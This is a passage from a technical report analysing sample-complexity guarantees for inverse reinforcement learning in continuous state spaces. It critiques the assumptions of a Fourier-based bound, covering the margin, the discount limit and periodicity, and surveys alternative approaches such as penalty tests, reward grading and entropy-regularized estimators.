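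One would expect cubic decay from a density with three bounded derivatives in each variable. Integrating by parts three times in s′ and three times in s divides each coefficient by the cubes of the two frequencies. The boundary terms vanish only if the density and its derivatives take the same values at −1 and 1. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Projection by Convolution*, make the same periodicity assumption for ordinary reinforcement learning and call it necessary for methods based on Fourier series.

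Dexter and colleagues state the smoothness condition as a bound on a single sixth-order derivative, taken three times in s′ and three times in s. As printed, this isn't enough, because that derivative is zero for any part of the density that depends only on s′. In the example, the whole density for action 1 is of this kind. With γ = 0.2, their lemma would then put the coefficient of cos πs′ below 0.04, but it is 0.57. To fix this, one also has to bound the third derivative in s′ alone. The proof also uses the index i where it should use the frequency, which is about half as large. These corrections change the constants but leave the growth rate at β⁻³, provided one checks condition (ii) separately.

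If the coefficients instead shrink as (ij)^(−r), the same calculation gives a truncation error that falls as K^(−(r − 1)), so K grows as β^(−1/(r − 1)) and the total grows as β^(−2 − 2/(r − 1)). This decay guarantees condition (i) only if r is above 2, because differentiating φⱼ multiplies it by a factor proportional to j. The last column of the table uses the bound with one factor of K removed.

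| Decay exponent r | K grows as | Samples, Theorem 6 | Samples, one K removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | β^(−0.67) | β^(−3.33) | β^(−2.67) |
| 3 | β^(−0.5) | β^(−3) | β^(−2.5) |
| 4 | β^(−0.33) | β^(−2.67) | β^(−2.33) |
| 6 | β^(−0.2) | β^(−2.4) | β^(−2.2) |
| Exponential decay | log(1/β) | β^(−2) | β^(−2) |

All entries omit logarithmic factors in the number of samples. The continuous problem is hardly more sensitive to the margin than a finite one when transitions are very smooth, but the exponent in Theorem 6 approaches 4 as transitions become rougher.

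The last column has the same form as the result that Maran and colleagues prove for finding a near-optimal policy when the reward is known. In their result, the number of samples grows as ε^(−2 − d/(ν + 1)), where ε is the accuracy, d is the dimension of the state–action space and ν measures smoothness. They show that this is the best possible rate for their problem. Setting d = 1 and ν + 1 = r − 1 gives the exponents in the table. This agreement suggests that the factor K² could be reduced to K, but nobody has proved a matching lower bound for IRL in terms of β, so the exponents may not be optimal for IRL.

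### What the theorem requires in numbers

Take K = 10 basis functions, three actions, γ = 0.2, Δ = 1.1, β − cρ = 0.03 and δ = 0.05. Then ½ − γΔ = 0.28, and Theorem 6 requires

m ≥ 512/(0.03² × 0.28⁴) × 100 × ln 12,000 ≈ 87 billion

transitions for each action, or about 260 billion in all. These are favourable settings. With γ = 0.2, a reward three steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, and ten functions are few even for a one-dimensional problem.

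The allowance in condition (ii) accounts for about a factor of 60 in the sample requirement. Using the actual error of Ẑₐ instead reduces the requirement to about 1.4 billion samples per action. If β − cρ is 0.03 because the user set cρ to half of a margin of 0.06, a finer grid reduces the requirement by nearly another factor of four.

K = 10 must also satisfy condition (iii), which here limits the omitted coefficients to a total of 0.0003 per row. If the omitted coefficients added up to 0.5/K², for example, ten functions would leave out 0.005, about 17 times too much. The learner would then need 42 functions, which would raise the number of transitions from 87 billion to about 2 trillion.

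### Experiments with random polynomials

Dexter and colleagues tested the algorithms on randomly generated problems with polynomial transition densities. To build a density, they added up terms of the form a(x − b)²ʳ, with a and b drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and rescaled the sum so that it integrated to 1. For each action they generated two such densities, 𝒫₁ and 𝒫₂, and combined them as

P(s′|s) = (1 − s²)𝒫₁(s′) + s²𝒫₂(s′).

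The agent moves according to the first density in the middle of the interval, and this changes gradually to the second density at either end. Polynomials make it possible to calculate the true coefficients exactly and compare the estimates with them.

One experiment measured the error of the estimated coefficient matrix for a fixed transition function. It compared only the first K rows and columns, so it tested the bound on sampling error but not the truncation error.

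Another experiment ran the whole method with three actions and γ = 0.7, repeating it 320 times for each combination of sample size and K. A trial counted as correct if the recovered reward had a positive product with the advantage vectors at 100 states. The formula for this check in the appendix to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* uses the estimated matrices, but Dexter and colleagues presumably meant the true ones. Using the estimated matrices would make the test weak, because the linear program already forces those products to be at least 1 at its own grid states. Dexter and colleagues also simulated six steps from each of 100 starting states, averaged over 6,000 runs, and found that for several problems the expert's action had the highest expected reward at every starting state.

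The theorem doesn't cover these experiments. At γ = 0.7, condition (ii) requires Δ to be below 0.71, but Δ can't be less than 1 because the coefficient that links the constant function to itself is always 1. Any success the method had in these experiments shows that it can work where the proof gives no guarantee, but doesn't test the sample size in Theorem 6.

The most informative experiment varied the margin, β. For several random problems with different values of 1/β, Dexter and colleagues plotted how the share of 160 trials that recovered an approximately optimal reward changed with the number of samples. They report that β significantly affected how many samples the method needed. The 2019 experiments on finite problems had all used one value of β. The plot supports the claim that problems with smaller margins need more samples, but it doesn't establish whether the number grows as 1/β²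 or 1/β³, because the problems also differed in other ways and Dexter and colleagues don't fit a growth rate.

The values of β are themselves approximate. Dexter and colleagues computed them by running the linear program on the exact coefficients with K = 11 and taking one over the norm of the solution. The appendix gives the norm as the largest coefficient instead of the sum of absolute values, which would overstate β if they computed it that way. They also assume that truncation hardly matters at K = 11 because polynomials are infinitely differentiable. Differentiability doesn't justify this assumption for a trigonometric basis, because the random polynomials generally take different values at −1 and 1, so their coefficients shrink only as 1/i.

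## Which assumptions of the continuous bound fail in ordinary problems?

Dexter and colleagues write that requiring a positive margin does not limit where their algorithm applies, because every problem with a strictly optimal solution is β-separable for some β > 0. The statement is correct, but strict optimality is itself a severe restriction when the state space is an interval. If transitions vary continuously with the state, a policy can be strictly optimal everywhere only if it takes the same action everywhere.

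### An expert who switches actions has no margin

Let V be the value of the expert's policy, and let Dₐ(s) be the expected value of V at the next state after action a in state s. The reward depends only on the state, so Q(s, a) = R(s) + γDₐ(s), and the better of two actions has the larger Dₐ(s). If the density Pₐ(s′|s) varies continuously with s, so does Dₐ(s), because it is the average of V weighted by that density. This holds even if R and V have jumps.

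Suppose the expert takes action 1 just to the left of some state s₀ and action 2 just to the right. Optimality requires D₁ ≥ D₂ on the left and D₂ ≥ D₁ on the right, so by continuity the two are equal at s₀. A positive margin β would require D₁ − D₂ to be at least β on the left and at most −β on the right, which is impossible for a continuous function, so β = 0 whatever the reward.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. With finitely many actions, the set of states where a given action is strictly better than all the others is open. If the policy is strictly optimal everywhere, these sets are disjoint and cover the state space. A connected space cannot be divided into two or more disjoint non-empty open sets, so a single action must be best everywhere. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary reinforcement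 learning, where the gap between the best two actions vanishes on the boundaries between action regions.

Consider an agent on a circular track of length 2, with positions from −1 to 1 and the two ends joined. Steering right gives the next state the density ½ + 0.4 sin π(s′ − s), which is highest half a unit to the agent's right. Steering left gives ½ − 0.4 sin π(s′ − s). The expert steers towards 0 by the shorter route, so it goes right from negative positions and left from positive ones. Under the reward cos πs, which is highest at 0, the expert's action has an advantage of

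0.8 |sin πs|

over the other action, for any discount factor (in the units of β, that is, after dividing by γ). The advantage is 0.8 a quarter of the way round the track and zero at the two points where the expert switches, 0 and its opposite.

In a finite problem, one could relabel the actions so that the expert always takes "action 1". Here, relabelling still leaves the advantage at zero at the switching points. Before relabelling, each steering direction needed only three basis functions, but the relabelled density jumps at 0, where the expert changes direction. In its coefficient matrix, the entries that link sin πs′ to sin mπs are about 0.51/m in absolute value for even m, so the sum of their absolute values is infinite. Conditions (ii) and (iii) of Theorem 6, which limit such sums, therefore fail for every Δ and every K.

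Dividing the track into n cells restores a positive margin, but if the switching points lie on cell edges, the expert's advantage in the nearest cells is only about 2.5/n under the same reward. Making the cells ten times smaller therefore multiplies 1/β² by about a hundred.

### Small gaps on a small share of states

The expert on the track has a clear preference almost everywhere, and its advantage, or gap, is below 0.05 in only about 4% of states. A condition from statistical theory allows small gaps but limits how many states have them. It requires that the share of states with a gap between 0 and ε be at most a constant times ε^q. With q = 0 the condition restricts nothing, and with q = ∞ every gap must be either zero or above a fixed minimum. On the track, q = 1, since the share is about 0.8ε for small ε.

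The condition comes from classification, where Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, used it to prove that errors can fall faster than the usual 1/√N rate. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. A wrong action loses a lot of value where the gap is large, but a learner is also less likely to choose it there.

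In *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates*, Rigollet and Zeevi (2010) proved that the best action can't switch between situations if the exponent q is too large. In the bandit problems they studied, an agent observes a situation and picks one of two actions, and its choice doesn't affect later situations. Suppose situations lie on an interval and each action's expected reward changes by at most L times the distance moved. Within a distance of ε/(2L) from a switching point, the gap between the two expected rewards is then at most ε. The share of such situations is proportional to ε, so q can't exceed 1 unless one action is best throughout. Perchet and Rigollet (2011), in *The multi-armed bandit problem with covariates*, extend the result to more than two actions. The margin in Theorem 6 corresponds to q = ∞, so an argument closely related to the switching-point argument was published in the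 bandit literature a decade before the continuous IRL bound.

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) applied the weaker condition to learning from a fixed set of transitions in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner's Q-values are off by about e, it picks a wrong action only where the gap is at most about 2e, and each such mistake reduces the return by at most that much. The total loss is therefore of order e × e^q. If q = 1 and the error falls as 1/√m, the loss falls as 1/m. In a simulation with states in a square, two actions and γ = 0.9, the loss fell roughly as m^(−0.96). Hu and colleagues expect q = 1 in typical continuous problems and q = ∞ in finite ones, and they call strict separation "often unrealistic".

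Other work on reinforcement learning still assumes a uniform gap. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) needs one for its first guarantee on near-optimal policies, but describes the assumption as stringent and removes it in a later result. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the weaker condition but imposes it on the learner's successive estimates instead of on the optimal values. With continuous actions, even an expert who never switches has no margin, because an action very close to the expert's is almost as good. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) therefore measures how fast the value falls as the action moves away from the best one, and limits the share of states where it falls slowly.

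All these results concern learners who receive rewards as data. For IRL, the simplest replacement for the margin is approximate optimality. Suppose the learner can estimate the product of every reward of norm 1 with every advantage vector to within ε. It could then solve

maximise the average of α·F̂(s, a) over all s and all a ≠ 1, subject to α·F̂(s, a) ≥ −ε and ‖α‖₁ ≤ 1.

No margin is necessary, by an argument worked out here. Any reward of norm 1 that makes the expert optimal satisfies the constraints, so the program has a solution. The true products of that solution are at least −2ε, so one deviation gains at most 2γε and no policy beats the expert by more than 2γε/(1 − γ). Maximising the average keeps the program from returning a constant reward. On the track, the reward cos πs has an average product of 0.51, so the recovered reward has a true average of at least 0.51 − 2ε. With γ = 0.5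 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.41, and the expert is within 0.1 of optimal under the recovered reward.

To get such estimates for an expert who switches, the learner should estimate the smooth density of each steering direction separately and apply the known switch exactly, because expanding the relabelled density would bring back the infinite sums.

### The discount factor must be below one half

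Condition (ii) requires the absolute values in each row of the coefficient matrix to sum to at most Δ, with Δ below 1/(2γ). A different choice of basis can't push Δ below 1 as long as the constant function has coefficients c₁, c₂, … with a finite absolute sum. Because every density integrates to 1, the constant function has the same expected value after a transition as before it. In coefficients, this means that cᵀZₐ = cᵀ, and therefore

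‖c‖₁ = ‖cᵀZₐ‖₁ ≤ ‖c‖₁ ‖Zₐ‖∞.

Dividing by ‖c‖₁ gives ‖Zₐ‖∞ ≥ 1, so Δ is at least 1 and γ must be below one half. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than 0.1% of an immediate one. The corollary that gives the β⁻³ rate assumes Δ < 1/(4γ), so it requires γ below one quarter.

Many problems have a larger Δ and a tighter limit. If an agent on the circular track moves an eighth of a lap per step with very little noise, Δ is close to √2. The last column of the table uses the relaxed condition Δ < 1/γ, which is enough for the part of the proof that bounds how errors spread.

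| Problem | Δ | γ allowed by Theorem 6 | γ allowed by the relaxed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible Δ | 1 | below 0.50 | below 1 |
| Precise moves on the circular track | 1.41 | below 0.35 | below 0.71 |
| The 2021 experiment | 1.45 | below 0.34 | below 0.69 |

The experiment used γ = 0.7, which narrowly fails to meet even the relaxed limit, so the proof's bound on the error is infinite. Yet Dexter and colleagues found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell linearly with m/K², as the formula in Theorem 6 predicts. If their success check used the true coefficients, the norm condition is more a limitation of the proof than of the method.

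Measuring errors by a function's largest absolute value would probably remove the limit. Repeatedly averaging a function over the next state can never increase that value. The proof uses sums of absolute coefficients instead, so with Δ = 1.45 it allows for 41-fold growth over ten steps that cannot happen. If the absolute error of an estimated density integrates to at most η, one estimated step can increase the largest absolute value by a factor of at most 1 + η. A proof based on largest values should therefore work for any γ below 1 once η is small enough, but the paper doesn't contain one.

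### What the Fourier lemma leaves out

From their bound on the sixth-order derivative of the density, Dexter and colleagues conclude that

|Zₐ(i, j)| < Δ/(ζ(3)i³j³), where ζ(3) ≈ 1.202.

But the derivative gives no information about coefficients that involve the constant function, whose frequency is zero. This doesn't matter in the first row, which has to be (1, 0, 0, …) because densities integrate to 1, but it does matter in the first column, which describes where the action leads on average over all starting states.

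Suppose an action always takes the agent to a uniformly random point between −½ and ½. The density doesn't depend on s, so the sixth derivative is zero. But the first column contains entries of 0.90/m for odd frequencies m, and these entries shrink far more slowly than the lemma allows. K then has to grow as 1/β instead of 1/√β, and the number of samples in Theorem 6 grows as β⁻⁴ instead of β⁻³.

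One can restore the β⁻³ rate by averaging the density over starting states and also bounding the second derivative of this average in s′. This condition is slightly weaker than the third-derivative bound suggested earlier, but it is enough because each row has only one entry in the first column, so these entries need to fall only as 1/i².

The proof uses the index instead of the frequency, which greatly changes the constants because cos πs has index 3 but frequency 1. In the three-function example from the previous section, action 2 has a coefficient of −0.2 between cos πs′ and cos πs, but the lemma with Δ = 1 would require its absolute value to be below 0.0012. The paper also uses 1 instead of 1/√2 as the constant basis function. Taken literally, this doubles the constant part of the estimated advantage vector, so in that example the algorithm would estimate 1.2 + 0.2 cos πs instead of the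 correct 0.6 + 0.2 cos πs, however much data it had. The paper mentions an "appropriately scaled" trigonometric basis elsewhere, so the 1 is presumably a misprint.

The requirement of periodicity is a bigger obstacle in practice. It suits joint angles and compass headings, but not positions along a street. If the expected value of some basis function after an action differs between the starting states −1 and 1, its coefficients fall only as 1/m along a row, so the sum of their absolute values is infinite. This happens when an agent moves short distances along a street, because its next states are very different at the two ends. Conditions (ii) and (iii) therefore fail for every K.

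A mismatch in the next state s′ is less harmful, because the slow decay is then down the columns and the row sums can stay finite. The random polynomials in the experiments have this kind of mismatch, since they depend on the starting state only through s², which is equal at both ends of the interval.

Using only cosines avoids the problem, because they do not require the two ends to match. The functions 1/√2 and cos(πm(s + 1)/2), for m = 1, 2, 3, …, are orthonormal on the interval and never exceed 1. If the density has two bounded derivatives in each variable, including mixed ones, its coefficients fall at least as fast as 1/(i²j²). The coefficients left out of a row then add up to order 1/K, so K grows as 1/β and Theorem 6 gives β⁻⁴. By this calculation, smooth but non-periodic transitions add an extra factor of 1/β, provided Δ is small enough.

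### More than one dimension

States with D coordinates need products of one-dimensional basis functions. With K functions per coordinate, there are K^D products and K^(2D) coefficients to estimate for each action. The table, calculated for this report, extends the earlier numerical example to more dimensions. It keeps K = 10, three actions, γ = 0.2, Δ = 1.1 and β − cρ = 0.03 fixed, which is optimistic, and accounts for the larger range of the averaged terms in higher dimensions.

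| D | Basis functions | Grid states at spacing 0.1 | Transitions per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 87 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 52 trillion |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 28 quadrillion |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Smoother transitions help only by allowing a smaller K. If the coefficients decay as the inverse cube of the index in every coordinate, K is of order β^(−1/2) and the number of samples grows as β^(−2 − D). In six dimensions, halving the margin β multiplies the number of samples by about 256.

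Dexter and colleagues argue that exponential growth is probably unavoidable in general. If each coordinate takes |S| values and the transitions are arbitrary, a problem with D coordinates can be equivalent to any problem with |S|^D states. The 2021 lower bound grows with the number of states, so exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary finite transitions. This doesn't prove the same for smooth transitions, because smoothness excludes most of those problems. However, the best possible rate that Maran and colleagues proved for ordinary reinforcement learning also has an exponent that grows with the dimension.

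Strong smoothness in all coordinates jointly would reduce the number of functions a learner needs. If each coefficient falls as the inverse cube of the product of its indices, most of the K^D functions contribute almost nothing, and the learner can keep only those with a small index product. In six dimensions, 195 functions have an index product of at most 10, compared with a million on the full grid. Keeping only those 195 omits about 10% of the total bound on a row, compared with 2% for the full grid. This decay requires bounded derivatives of very high order, which is itself a strong structural assumption.

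Dexter and colleagues propose splitting the coordinates into independent groups. Their Theorem 8 assumes that, for every action, the transition density is a product with one factor per group. If each group has a reward that solves its IRL problem, the sum of these rewards solves the whole problem. A six-dimensional problem with three groups of two coordinates could then be solved as three two-dimensional problems. They motivate the split with research on human behaviour, which suggests that people break complex tasks into parts.

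The proof analyses each group separately over many steps, which works only because the expert takes the same action in every state. If the expert reacts to more than one group, factorised transitions don't give a factorised problem. For example, if a driver brakes when a pedestrian appears, the car's speed depends on the pedestrian's position, even if the two would otherwise move independently.

The theorem's conditions are stronger than necessary when the expert takes the same action in every state. A reward that solves one group's problem also solves the whole problem if the reward for every other group is zero, because the expert's action is then strictly better in every state. This further reduces the computation, but the recovered reward may ignore most of what the expert cares about.

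The theorem also excludes a natural case in which a robot has an arm and wheels, action 2 differs from the expert's action only in its effect on the arm, and action 3 differs only in its effect on the wheels. Action 3 duplicates the expert's action in the arm group, and action 2 duplicates it in the wheel group, so neither group has a reward that makes the expert's action strictly optimal. The sum of the two groups' rewards can still solve the full problem if the expert's action is at least tied for best in each group and every alternative action is strictly worse in at least one.

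### A known policy and uniform starting states

The learner must also know the expert's action in every state, which Kamoutsi and colleagues see as a limitation. Where Theorem 6 applies, this assumption is barely restrictive. If the margin is positive and transitions are continuous, the expert takes the same action in every state, so the learner can infer the entire policy from a single observation.

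The assumption matters when the expert switches actions, because finitely many observations never show exactly where the switch happens. On the circular track, 100 labelled states at random positions leave an unlabelled stretch averaging about 0.04 in length around each switching point. The expert's advantage there is at most about 0.1, so a wrong guess about its action matters little if the learner accepts approximate optimality. If the learner requires strict optimality, any wrong guess counts as failure.

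The bound also assumes that starting states are drawn uniformly over the whole interval. If they follow another known density μ(s), the learner can replace the factor 2 in the coefficient estimates with 1/μ(s). Where μ is a tenth of the uniform density, the averaged terms can be ten times as large, and Hoeffding's inequality requires up to a hundred times as many samples. Reweighting can't make up for regions where no samples start. A driver's trips contain few starting states in which the car is about to leave the road at high speed, but the learner would need to see the outcome of every action there.

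## Which other assumptions give guarantees in large or continuous spaces?

Most of the trouble with the continuous bound comes from requiring the expert's action to be best in every state by a fixed margin. Several later papers relax this requirement, some by accepting rewards under which the expert is only nearly optimal and others by assuming an entropy-regularized expert. They need other assumptions instead, and they don't all recover the same thing.

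### A penalty test for Lipschitz dynamics

Kamoutsi and colleagues let both states and actions be continuous. They assume that states and actions lie in closed, bounded regions and that transitions are Lipschitz. The Lipschitz condition means that, for some constant ℓ, moving the current state or action by a distance x changes the expected value of any function of the next state by at most ℓx, provided the function's slope is at most 1. The expert may switch actions, randomise or use memory.

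Their paper uses costs, but its optimality test is easier to follow with rewards. Take any candidate value function V and define the penalty

ζ(s, a) = V(s) − R(s, a) − γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. This is the penalty from the formula for the feasible reward set, except that V need not be the expert's value function. As with potential shaping, every V except the first cancels along a trajectory, so a policy's expected total discounted penalty is V at the start minus the policy's return. If ζ is never negative, no policy can earn more than V at the start, and if the expert's total penalty is zero, the expert earns exactly that much and is optimal. Linear-programming duality gives the converse, that every reward for which the expert is optimal has such a V.

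The total penalty is the integral of ζ over the expert's occupancy measure, which gives the discounted number of visits to each part of the state–action space. The learner can estimate this integral from demonstrations alone, so it doesn't need to know the expert's action in every state.

The test also has an approximate version. If the expert's total penalty is at most ε and ζ is at least −ε everywhere, the expert's return is within ε + ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible, which is 11ε when γ = 0.9.

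The converse also requires V to be Lipschitz, a condition the paper does not state. Suppose an agent moves around a circle and its angle x doubles at every step, whatever action it takes. These transitions are Lipschitz with ℓ = 2. If the reward is cos x, the value is the sum of γᵗcos(2ᵗx), which for γ ≥ ½ is Weierstrass's example of a continuous function that is not differentiable anywhere. No Lipschitz V then passes the exact test, although for any ε > 0 some pass the approximate one. The problem disappears if γℓ < 1, or if noise makes the density of the next state change smoothly with the current state and action.

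### Excluding constant rewards

A constant reward passes the test with ζ = 0 everywhere. Kamoutsi et al. exclude constant rewards by requiring ζ to integrate to 1 over the whole state–action space. This works in the exact test as long as the agent can reach the whole space.

In the approximate test, requiring ζ to integrate to 1 excludes the zero reward only when ε is small. If the reward is zero and V is a constant k, the penalty ζ is (1 − γ)k everywhere and the expert's total penalty is k. For ζ to integrate to 1, k must equal 1/((1 − γ) × volume), where the volume is that of the state–action space. In the paper's experiment, the volume is 400 and γ = 0.99, so k = 0.25. A guarantee with ε of 0.25 or more therefore doesn't exclude the zero reward there.

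### Randomly chosen constraints

The learner writes R as a weighted sum of K_R basis functions and V as a weighted sum of K_V others, with the absolute weights in each sum adding up to at most θ. A linear program then minimizes ε over these weights. The smallest achievable ε depends on how closely the basis functions can match a suitable reward and its value function, including their slopes. It is harder to choose basis functions for the value function in advance, because its shape depends on the transitions.

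The condition ζ ≥ −ε applies to infinitely many state–action pairs. Instead of a grid, Kamoutsi and colleagues use the scenario approach, which draws pairs at random and imposes the condition only on those. With q = K_R + K_V + 1 unknowns, the solution violates the condition on at most a share η of all pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled pairs is at least

(2/η)(ln(1/δ) + q ln(2/η)) + 2q.

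This does not limit the size of the violations. But ζ changes by at most a constant Λ times the distance moved, so a violation of more than ε at one pair implies violations throughout a ball of radius ε/Λ around it. With D state dimensions and D_A action dimensions, the ball takes up a share of the state-action space of order (ε/Λ)^(D + D_A). If η is smaller than this share, no violation can exceed ε. The number of sampled pairs needed therefore grows as ε^−(D + D_A). Halving ε multiplies it by 4 with one state dimension and one action dimension, and by 256 with six state dimensions and two action dimensions.

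If the learner knows the transitions, these pairs are only rows in a linear program and require no data. Otherwise, it has to estimate E[V(s′)] at each pair with order K_V θ²/ε² simulator calls, up to logarithms. It also needs

N ≥ 8θ²b²K_R ln(8K_R/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

demonstrations, where b is the largest absolute value of any reward basis function. The factor K_R is avoidable for the same reason as the factor p in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The paper's Λ also contains an unnecessary √K_R and √K_V.

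The experiment uses a one-dimensional system in which the next state is −1.5 times the current state plus the action plus noise. State and action both range from −10 to 10, and the cost is the sum of their squares. The cost is represented with nine basis functions and V with three. Over 1,000 repetitions, the recovered cost passed the approximate test more often as the number of sampled pairs grew. When the transitions were unknown, the method needed many more pairs to reach the same success rate.

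The theory requires far more pairs than the experiment needed. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and θ = 1, the formulas give about 2.6 quadrillion pairs (calculated here), and removing the unnecessary square roots would reduce this only by a factor of about eight. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that drawing pairs from the states the expert visits might scale better, but they leave this as an open question.

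### Why linear MDPs are not enough for the feasible set

Ordinary reinforcement learning often handles large state spaces by assuming a linear MDP. The learner knows p features φ₁, …, φₚ of the state and action, and both the transitions and the reward are linear in them:

Pₐ(s′|s) = Σₖ φₖ(s, a)μₖ(s′) and R(s, a) = Σₖ wₖφₖ(s, a).

The functions μₖ and the weights wₖ are unknown and may change from step to step. The density does not have to be smooth in s′, unlike in the basis expansion of Dexter and colleagues.

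Three features are nearly enough for the circular track to fit this description, because the densities for steering right and steering left are built from 1, sin πs and cos πs with opposite signs. The reward cos πs has to be a fourth feature, so p = 4. The expert who steers towards 0 has no margin, but that doesn't matter here.

The assumption constrains the environment and the reward but not the expert's policy. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses a one-step problem to show why this rules out learning the feasible set efficiently. The problem has n states, two actions and one feature, which is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so in every state action 1 has the same reward w and action 2 has reward 0. If the expert always takes action 1, any w from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes action 2 in a single state, only w = 0 is feasible, because that state requires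 w ≤ 0 and the others require w ≥ 0.

One exceptional state thus changes the whole set, and the learner has to query the expert state by state to find it. By the theorem, the learner needs at least n queries. By this report's own calculation, a learner that picks states at random and accepts a failure probability of δ still needs at least (1 − 2δ)n queries, or 90% of the states for δ = 0.05. In a continuous space, no finite number of queries is enough.

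The same holds for experts who are suboptimal by a known amount, and for any broader class of problems that includes linear MDPs. But Lazzati and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the learner knows the expert's policy, on the order of H⁵p(p + ln(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states.

### Grading rewards instead

Suppose the expert in the one-step problem has one exceptional state, and the learner misses it and accepts w = 1. If all n starting states are equally likely, the expert falls short of the optimum by only 1/n under this reward. With a million states, the expert is almost optimal under the reward, but the reward is still outside the feasible set.

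Lazzati and colleagues therefore grade each reward by how far the expert's return falls below the best possible return under that reward. A grade of 0 means the reward is feasible. In their example, an expert offered a muffin, cake or soup chooses the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup gets a grade of 0.01. If the muffin's reward were 0, the grade would be 1. Swapping the rewards for cake and soup changes neither grade, because we can't tell from the expert's choice how the expert ranks those two.

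To compute a grade, the learner needs two numbers. It estimates the expert's return by averaging over demonstrations. For the best possible return, it uses reward-free exploration, which collects enough data about the environment to plan for any reward that someone specifies later. The resulting algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a reward and a threshold and reports whether the estimated grade is below the threshold. Up to logarithms, all grades are accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after order

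- H³p ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, and
- H⁵p(p + ln(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes.

With a threshold of ε, the algorithm accepts every feasible reward and rejects every reward whose true grade is above 2ε. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 1.2 million demonstrations and 280 million episodes for p = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

The demonstration bound seems to have one factor of H too many. At each step, the weights have Euclidean norm at most √p and the features have norm at most 1, so averaging over N demonstrations gives an error of order √(p/N) per step and H√(p/N) over all H steps. By this argument, on the order of H²p/ε² demonstrations are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

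With finitely many states and no features, classifying a single fixed reward requires H³n|A| ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes, fewer by a factor of about n than classifying all rewards. Lazzati and colleagues prove that both finite-state rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors. They have no lower bound for linear MDPs, but they conjecture that even one reward needs on the order of p² episodes there.

The 2025 paper extends the method to an expert whose suboptimality lies in a known range. The grade is then the distance from that range, and the rates stay the same. The paper also covers fixed datasets, but only for finite state spaces.

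Like the feasible set, grades don't rule out the zero reward, which gets a perfect grade whenever the expert is optimal. A grade also shrinks in proportion to the reward, so dividing a bad reward by 100 makes it look 100 times more compatible. A user choosing a reward to train on therefore needs to constrain its size or how much it separates good policies from bad ones.

### The smallest reward that explains a noisy expert

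The fast-rate theorem for entropy-regularized experts required known reward features. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the expert's Q-values have smoothness ν, which for whole-number ν roughly means ν bounded derivatives. The state space is a D-dimensional cube, the number of actions is finite, and the learner observes m steps of one long expert trajectory. The expert's preferred action can still differ between states, because its action probabilities change gradually near the point where the preference switches.

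If the expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the compatible rewards are

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)],

where f is any function of the state with a finite mean square. The last two terms are potential shaping. From this family, Belomestny et al. choose the reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. There is exactly one such reward, but nothing makes it the expert's own.

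The smallest compatible reward can differ greatly from the true one. In the two-state example, with λ = 0.4, γ = 0.5 and a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the smallest compatible reward (calculated here) is about 0.35 higher for action 1 than for action 2 but only about 0.13 higher in state 1 than in state 2, so it mostly restates the policy. If the environment changed so that both actions had the same effect on the next state, an agent with this reward would still choose action 1 about 71% of the time, almost as often as before, although an agent with the true reward would be indifferent between the actions.

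To estimate the smallest reward, the learner fits the policy by maximum likelihood, takes logarithms and removes whatever part of the result shaping can explain. The last step is an orthogonal projection, so it cannot enlarge the mean-square error. With a suitable class of neural networks for the policy, the squared error of the reward is of order

(λ²|A|τ/m)^(2ν/(2ν + D)),

up to logarithms and constants, where τ is the number of steps the expert's trajectory takes to forget where it started. A lower bound has the same form without τ, so no method can improve on how this rate depends on m, λ or |A|. (The lower bound is for a family of rewards with a fixed shaping function instead of the smallest reward.)

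The dimension appears in the exponent, so when ν = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension, 32 times in six and 4,096 times in twenty.

This estimator needs the exact transitions and the exact distribution of states the expert visits. Belomestny and colleagues also construct one that needs only data. It uses a Galerkin approximation, which replaces the transition operator with its projection onto K basis functions and adds an error of order K^(−ν/D)/(1 − γ). The learner then solves the resulting linear equations step by step along a second expert trajectory. The analysis measures errors by their mean square under the expert's state distribution. Averaging over the next state cannot increase this mean square, so the analysis works for every γ below 1, unlike that of Dexter and colleagues.

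But the guarantee for this practical version is much weaker. One term multiplies the policy error by a constant that is at least K⁸|A|⁴ for any choice of basis, according to a calculation made for this report. A larger K reduces the Galerkin error but increases this term. For ν = 2 and D = 1, the best choice of K gives an error bound that falls only as m^(−0.08), even ignoring the error from solving the equations. Halving the bound would take about 5,800 times as much data, instead of about 6 times as much. The matching upper and lower bounds therefore apply to an estimator that can't be computed without a model of the environment.

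### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) considers the same kind of expert but lets the user choose which compatible reward to recover. The user specifies a reference policy π₀ and a function g, and requires the average reward under π₀ to equal g(s) in every state s. For example, an economist who knows that doing nothing has a reward of 0 can choose the π₀ that always does nothing and set g to 0.

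With λ = 1, the method, called GenPQR, finds the function Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π₀,

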